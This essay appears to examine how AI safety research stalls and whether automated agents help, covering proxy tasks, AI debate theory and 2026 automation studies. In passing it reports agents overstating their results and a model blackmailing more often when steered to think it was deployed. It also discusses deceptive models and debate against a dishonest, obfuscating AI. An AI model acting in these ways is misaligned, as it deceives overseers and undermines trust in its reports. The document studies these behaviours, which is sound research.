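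A proxy task can test whether researchers understand something. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason step by step. They compared a trained model with a base version that lacked this training and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base version reconsidered fairly well. They guessed that it could already reconsider but didn't do so at the right times. To check, they had the base version write and used the trained model only to signal when to reconsider. This combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. Venhoff and Arcuschin devised this task after forming their hypothesis, but it could still have proved them wrong.

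### Can a proxy or a deadline lead research astray?

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that reacts only to thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every model that deceives people without spelling it out. They recommend repeatedly asking how the task might differ from the goal and testing on other kinds of data. This is sensible but requires a fairly clear idea of the goal. Researchers who disagree about whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther will also disagree about whether a given test of lie detectors is sound. This approach therefore requires conceptual work, but only as much as the next task needs.

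In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to requiring researchers to explain in advance how their work will help, which Ngo thinks is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. They might never have started if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years.

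Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Ngo then distinguished engineering, which may make models safer without explaining them, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wants more science, partly because people could know in advance that a solution based on it would work. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. Nanda's team grants that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team describes the two weeks as a time to check in, after which a promising project can continue.

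Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, because we rarely remember the curious people who found nothing. Newton himself spent years on alchemy. The two examples are evidence against requiring researchers to have a plan for changing the world, but not against requiring them to test their ideas. Newton could not have said what mechanics would be useful for, but he could check it against the orbits of the planets.

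Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also leaves objective tests until late. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds such tasks useful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching one. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model resorted to blackmail more often. A proxy task might have led the team to the wrong vector, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not increase blackmail. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have been worse, because it would have spoiled the measurement.

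In another project with Lindsey, a team led by Christina Lu spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then had testable questions, such as whether strengthening that direction makes it harder for users to persuade the model to break its rules. Nanda and colleagues attribute such successes to good judgement and to early access to new models, where much is still undiscovered. They expect that most researchers, who lack these advantages, will need a deadline.

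### How trials exposed a gap in the theory of debate

Research on AI debate has switched between experiment and theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to judge answers that are too hard for them to check. One AI system defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another chooses a claim to attack. They repeat this until they reach a claim a person can check. An argument about a huge change to a computer program might come down to which version of a library the company uses. Irving and colleagues proved that a person with little time could judge very hard problems this way, but they assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

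In 2020 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues ran trials with human debaters that revealed how much depended on that assumption. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that the honest debater can't find the false one, even if both know it exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

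Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater calls it prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to show which, and nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

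More trials would have produced more debates like this one, but not a way to win them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks up the answer. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each smaller claim is. Alice then picks a claim and calls Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim and Alice receives

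*a* × (*z* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability and *z* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The number *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In a simplified version of the example, exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, neither debater can tell which, and the person can check any one of them. Bob says one of the ten must be false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true.

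| Alice's verdict on Bob's 90 per cent | If the claim is true (9 times in 10) | If the claim is false (1 time in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Alice gains nothing on average. She could win only by finding the false claim, which would expose the flaw in her own argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's gains close to zero in general, and that he needs only moderately more computing power than she does. But the result about computing power assumes that she makes very few claims at a time, because the bound on Bob's effort includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

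Alice can also lose under the new rules when she is honest, because Bob may give low probabilities to many of her claims. She is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each of her claims changes with a probability of at most ε, her conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its steps, one error can overturn it, and ρ is 10. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones, so it rejects her answer even if it is right. Rejecting right answers makes debate less useful but doesn't make it less safe.

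An early version of the paper made its own conceptual mistake. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which measure how likely one claim is given others, and this made the main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and replaced the definition with one that uses the probability of each claim alone. A trial with debaters would probably not have revealed the error.

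### Matching the policy to the diagnosis

Google DeepMind's policy is right if researchers already agree on which results would answer their question. The theory of debate was clear enough to test in 2020, and the trials quickly exposed its weak point. Further trials under the old rules would have been a poor use of time after that. Trials make sense again now, because the new theorem doesn't establish whether language models can estimate probabilities as well as Bob has to.

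MIRI's policy of clarifying concepts first is right when nobody can specify what an answer would look like, as with uncertainty about mathematics before 2016. A proxy task can't help there, because researchers can't judge whether success on it would bring them closer to an answer. But conceptual work also needs tests that it could fail. Garrabrant and colleagues could check whether a proposed criterion implied the desirable properties that earlier work had listed, much as an experimenter checks a hypothesis against data. Soares admitted that people had to judge progress in the research that began in 2017 mostly by abstract arguments, which probably helps explain why he could not tell three years later what had gone wrong.

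When the cause of a stall is unknown, a short experiment is usually the better first step, mainly because little is lost if the guess is wrong. It may also expose a conceptual fault, as the debates did. The exception is an experiment whose score improves whatever happens. Google DeepMind's team could have kept lowering the error of its autoencoders for years without getting a result that gave it a reason to stop. A two-week limit would not have helped much unless the team had decided beforehand which result would make it rethink the question.

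## Does cheap automated research end both kinds of stall?

If conceptual confusion and empirical difficulty are different causes of stalled research, cheap experiments should restart a programme that lacks evidence but not one with a faulty question, which should collect more data without making progress. AI agents now make it possible to test this, because they can design and run experiments for a few dollars an hour. Language models already do much of the neuron description and circuit annotation.

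### Carlsmith's division of alignment research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts alignment research by how people can judge its quality. "Number-go-up" tasks produce a score that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) as examples. Normal science relies on experiments that people have to interpret, as in biology, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging it. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and futurism, where people's record is much weaker, and he expects this part of alignment research to be the hardest to automate safely.

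What Carlsmith calls conceptual research includes only some of the work that can resolve conceptual confusion. He excludes Einstein's work on relativity, although it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because people could check its predictions and mathematics. The mistaken belief about neurons was also a conceptual error, but experiments could test the correction once someone had thought of it.

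### Two measurements that disagree

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had wanted to know how quickly nerve cells reabsorb the chemicals they use to signal one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

Emma is a hypothetical researcher who refuses to do anything but experiments. She first suspects that one of the two measurements is wrong, but when she repeats both, she gets the same numbers. She tries other methods, and most give 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result persists. She concludes that biology is messy and that results sometimes depend on the method.

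The reader thinks an unexamined assumption explains the difference. Researchers got the shorter time by measuring how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells, and assumed it disappears mainly because the cells reabsorb it. If it mostly drifts out of the gap instead, they measured how fast it drifts. An agent that could repeat both experiments a thousand times would become more certain of both numbers, but it wouldn't learn why they seem to conflict.

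Carlsmith replied that a thought can be conceptual and still be testable. Once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, researchers can block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the gap still clears in a millisecond. The reader accepted that people can usually check a fault once an AI system has pointed it out, but said they can't check whether the system has missed any when it reports that a paper looks good. Carlsmith did not see why this should be harder than getting an AI system to suggest a better network design, and he expected companies to work on it because they want AI that is good at ordinary science.

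The reader's worry matters more for a stalled programme, because nobody has yet identified the assumption causing the trouble. Developers could measure part of the risk by giving a model papers with known hidden faults and counting how many it finds. This would test how well it detects the kinds of mistake people already recognise, which may not include the one holding up their own research.

### Ten failures with a score

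The best evidence that automation can relieve an empirical difficulty comes from tasks with a measurable score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one GPU, checked the scores and tried again.

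Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, the root of their product, so a method that achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

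The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading method for each also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the gains extended beyond particular tests. For seven of the failures, the team also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. The experiment is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply. Five agents working for two days at about $4 an hour each cost $960 in model fees, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost the team $1,200.

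Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, so the agents didn't need people to suggest a direction. But people had already done most of the conceptual work by choosing the failures and the benchmarks. In this study, deception meant a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. An agent can improve a score on that measure without deciding whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying.

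The agents also tended to adopt approaches that were already popular in the field. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that builds on a well-known earlier paper. On jailbreaks, they switched techniques when another one scored better, so a poor score can lead agents to abandon an approach. But if the literature and the benchmarks are based on the same false assumption, that assumption would not lower the score.

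### Better experiments but not better questions

Other work in 2026 separates designing an experiment from choosing what to study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems with the goal already fixed. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next ones. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

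Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This is roughly what we would expect if automation helps with empirical difficulty first, though a weak question may be uninteresting rather than conceptually confused.

Models have also done poorly at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, ten safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig, Joren and Benton then selected 92 pairs of proposals to which one researcher had confidently given very different scores. Other researchers shared that researcher's preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time,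 which is barely better than guessing, since coin tosses would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent on 92 pairs. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

These scores are only weak evidence that models can't make conceptual judgements. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another just 53 per cent of the time, so many of the proposals may not have had a clear order of merit. Baig and colleagues also studied what the researchers disagreed about.

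| Source of disagreement | Share | What might resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different factual expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% | An experiment |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Agreement on what the research is for |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% | A search of the literature |

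The remaining disagreements came from confusing text, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its prompt, and other causes. Only the second row looks much like a conceptual dispute. Some of the models' errors also came from a simple bias toward proposals that answered the prompt well. When the team hid the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same prompt. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

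Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *IdeaTaste*. They gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the human work but matched its concrete approaches far less well. However, this measure rewards agreement with the field, so a proposal that exposed a mistake everyone was making would score badly unless other researchers found the same mistake that year.

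### When a clear goal was not enough

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave agents a clear goal and an easy way to measure success. The agents still did badly when asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results.

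The agents had a well-framed question and could easily get evidence, but they lacked a good enough idea, like the person who wonders why a kettle hums and knows nothing about vapour bubbles. Experiments that are easy to run help such a person only if they also lead to new ideas.

There is little evidence on how well agents carry out whole research projects. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that produced a paper, which passed the first round of review at a workshop. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so this was not a demanding test, and passing it doesn't show whether agents can recognise a faulty question.

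### What AI has done in mathematics

Some results in mathematics suggest that AI systems can have deep ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release, and it scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical problems.

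A similar contrast can appear within a single model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reports, but it fits the idea that these models do best when someone else has already defined the task precisely.

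One explanation for the success in mathematics is that the questions were well posed. Erdős's conjecture is about points and distances, and mathematicians agreed long ago on what those are and on what would count as a proof. The other explanation is that the answers were easy to check. Finding a proof may take great originality, but anyone with the right training can check it step by step, and a computer can do so if someone writes it in a formal language. Quick checks let an AI system try many ideas and throw out the bad ones without waiting for a person.

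The two explanations lead to different advice for a stalled field. If agents' progress depends on exact questions, clarifying a concept should help them even when experiments remain slow, but if it depends on quick checks, a clearer concept will help only once somebody has turned it into a test.

### How to separate exactness from easy checking

Exactness and easy checking are hard to study separately because they usually occur together. For example, a computer can't check a proof until someone has stated the theorem exactly. The informative cases have only one of the two properties.

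| | Quick to check | Slow or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact question** | Is the unit distance conjecture true? | Will this model still be honest after a year of further training, on a fixed set of tests? |
| **Unclear question** | What was wrong with the search for a network's basic units in 2023, judged by what researchers found later? | Is a model lying when it plays a flat-earther? |

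For the exact question in the right-hand column, researchers could record agents' predictions and then run the long experiments. They would need to compare the agents' accuracy with their accuracy on quickly checked questions that human experts find equally hard. If the agents did about as well on both, exactness would be the better explanation for their success in mathematics. If they did much worse on the slow questions, easy checking would probably be more important.

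For the unclear question in the left-hand column, researchers would need a model that knows nothing published after 2023. They could give it the early papers on polysemantic neurons and ask why progress was so difficult. They already know one good answer, which is to look at what a neuron adds as well as what triggers it. The model could make ten suggestions and be told after each whether it was close. If it succeeded only with this feedback, the ability to check answers would seem to matter a great deal. If it failed even with the feedback, the lack of an exact question would be the more likely obstacle. A single success could be luck, so researchers would need many such episodes from the history of science.

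The 2026 studies cannot show which of the two explanations is right. The agents that reduced alignment failures had both a fixed target and a quick score, as the mathematical systems did. Epoch AI's agents also had both and still mostly failed, so having both does not guarantee success. *TASTE*'s existing data could provide a first hint if models were scored separately on pairs where people disagreed about facts and pairs where they disagreed about priorities, although 92 pairs are too few to split into many groups.

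### More data from the same mistake

Automated research could prolong a conceptual stall. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals to test whether models can recognise unsound methods, and they warn that agents may scale up flawed methodology. Agents could have lowered the error of sparse autoencoders much faster than Google DeepMind's team did, but they would have had no more reason to stop.

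The same agents could also have run the controls that people tend to skip, such as trying every method on an untrained network, rescoring every result under a second definition and repeating every training run with fifty random seeds. These checks are cheap when agents run them, and several would have exposed problems in interpretability research years earlier. But someone would have had to ask for them, and an agent rewarded only for reducing an error has no reason to suggest a test that might show the error doesn't matter.
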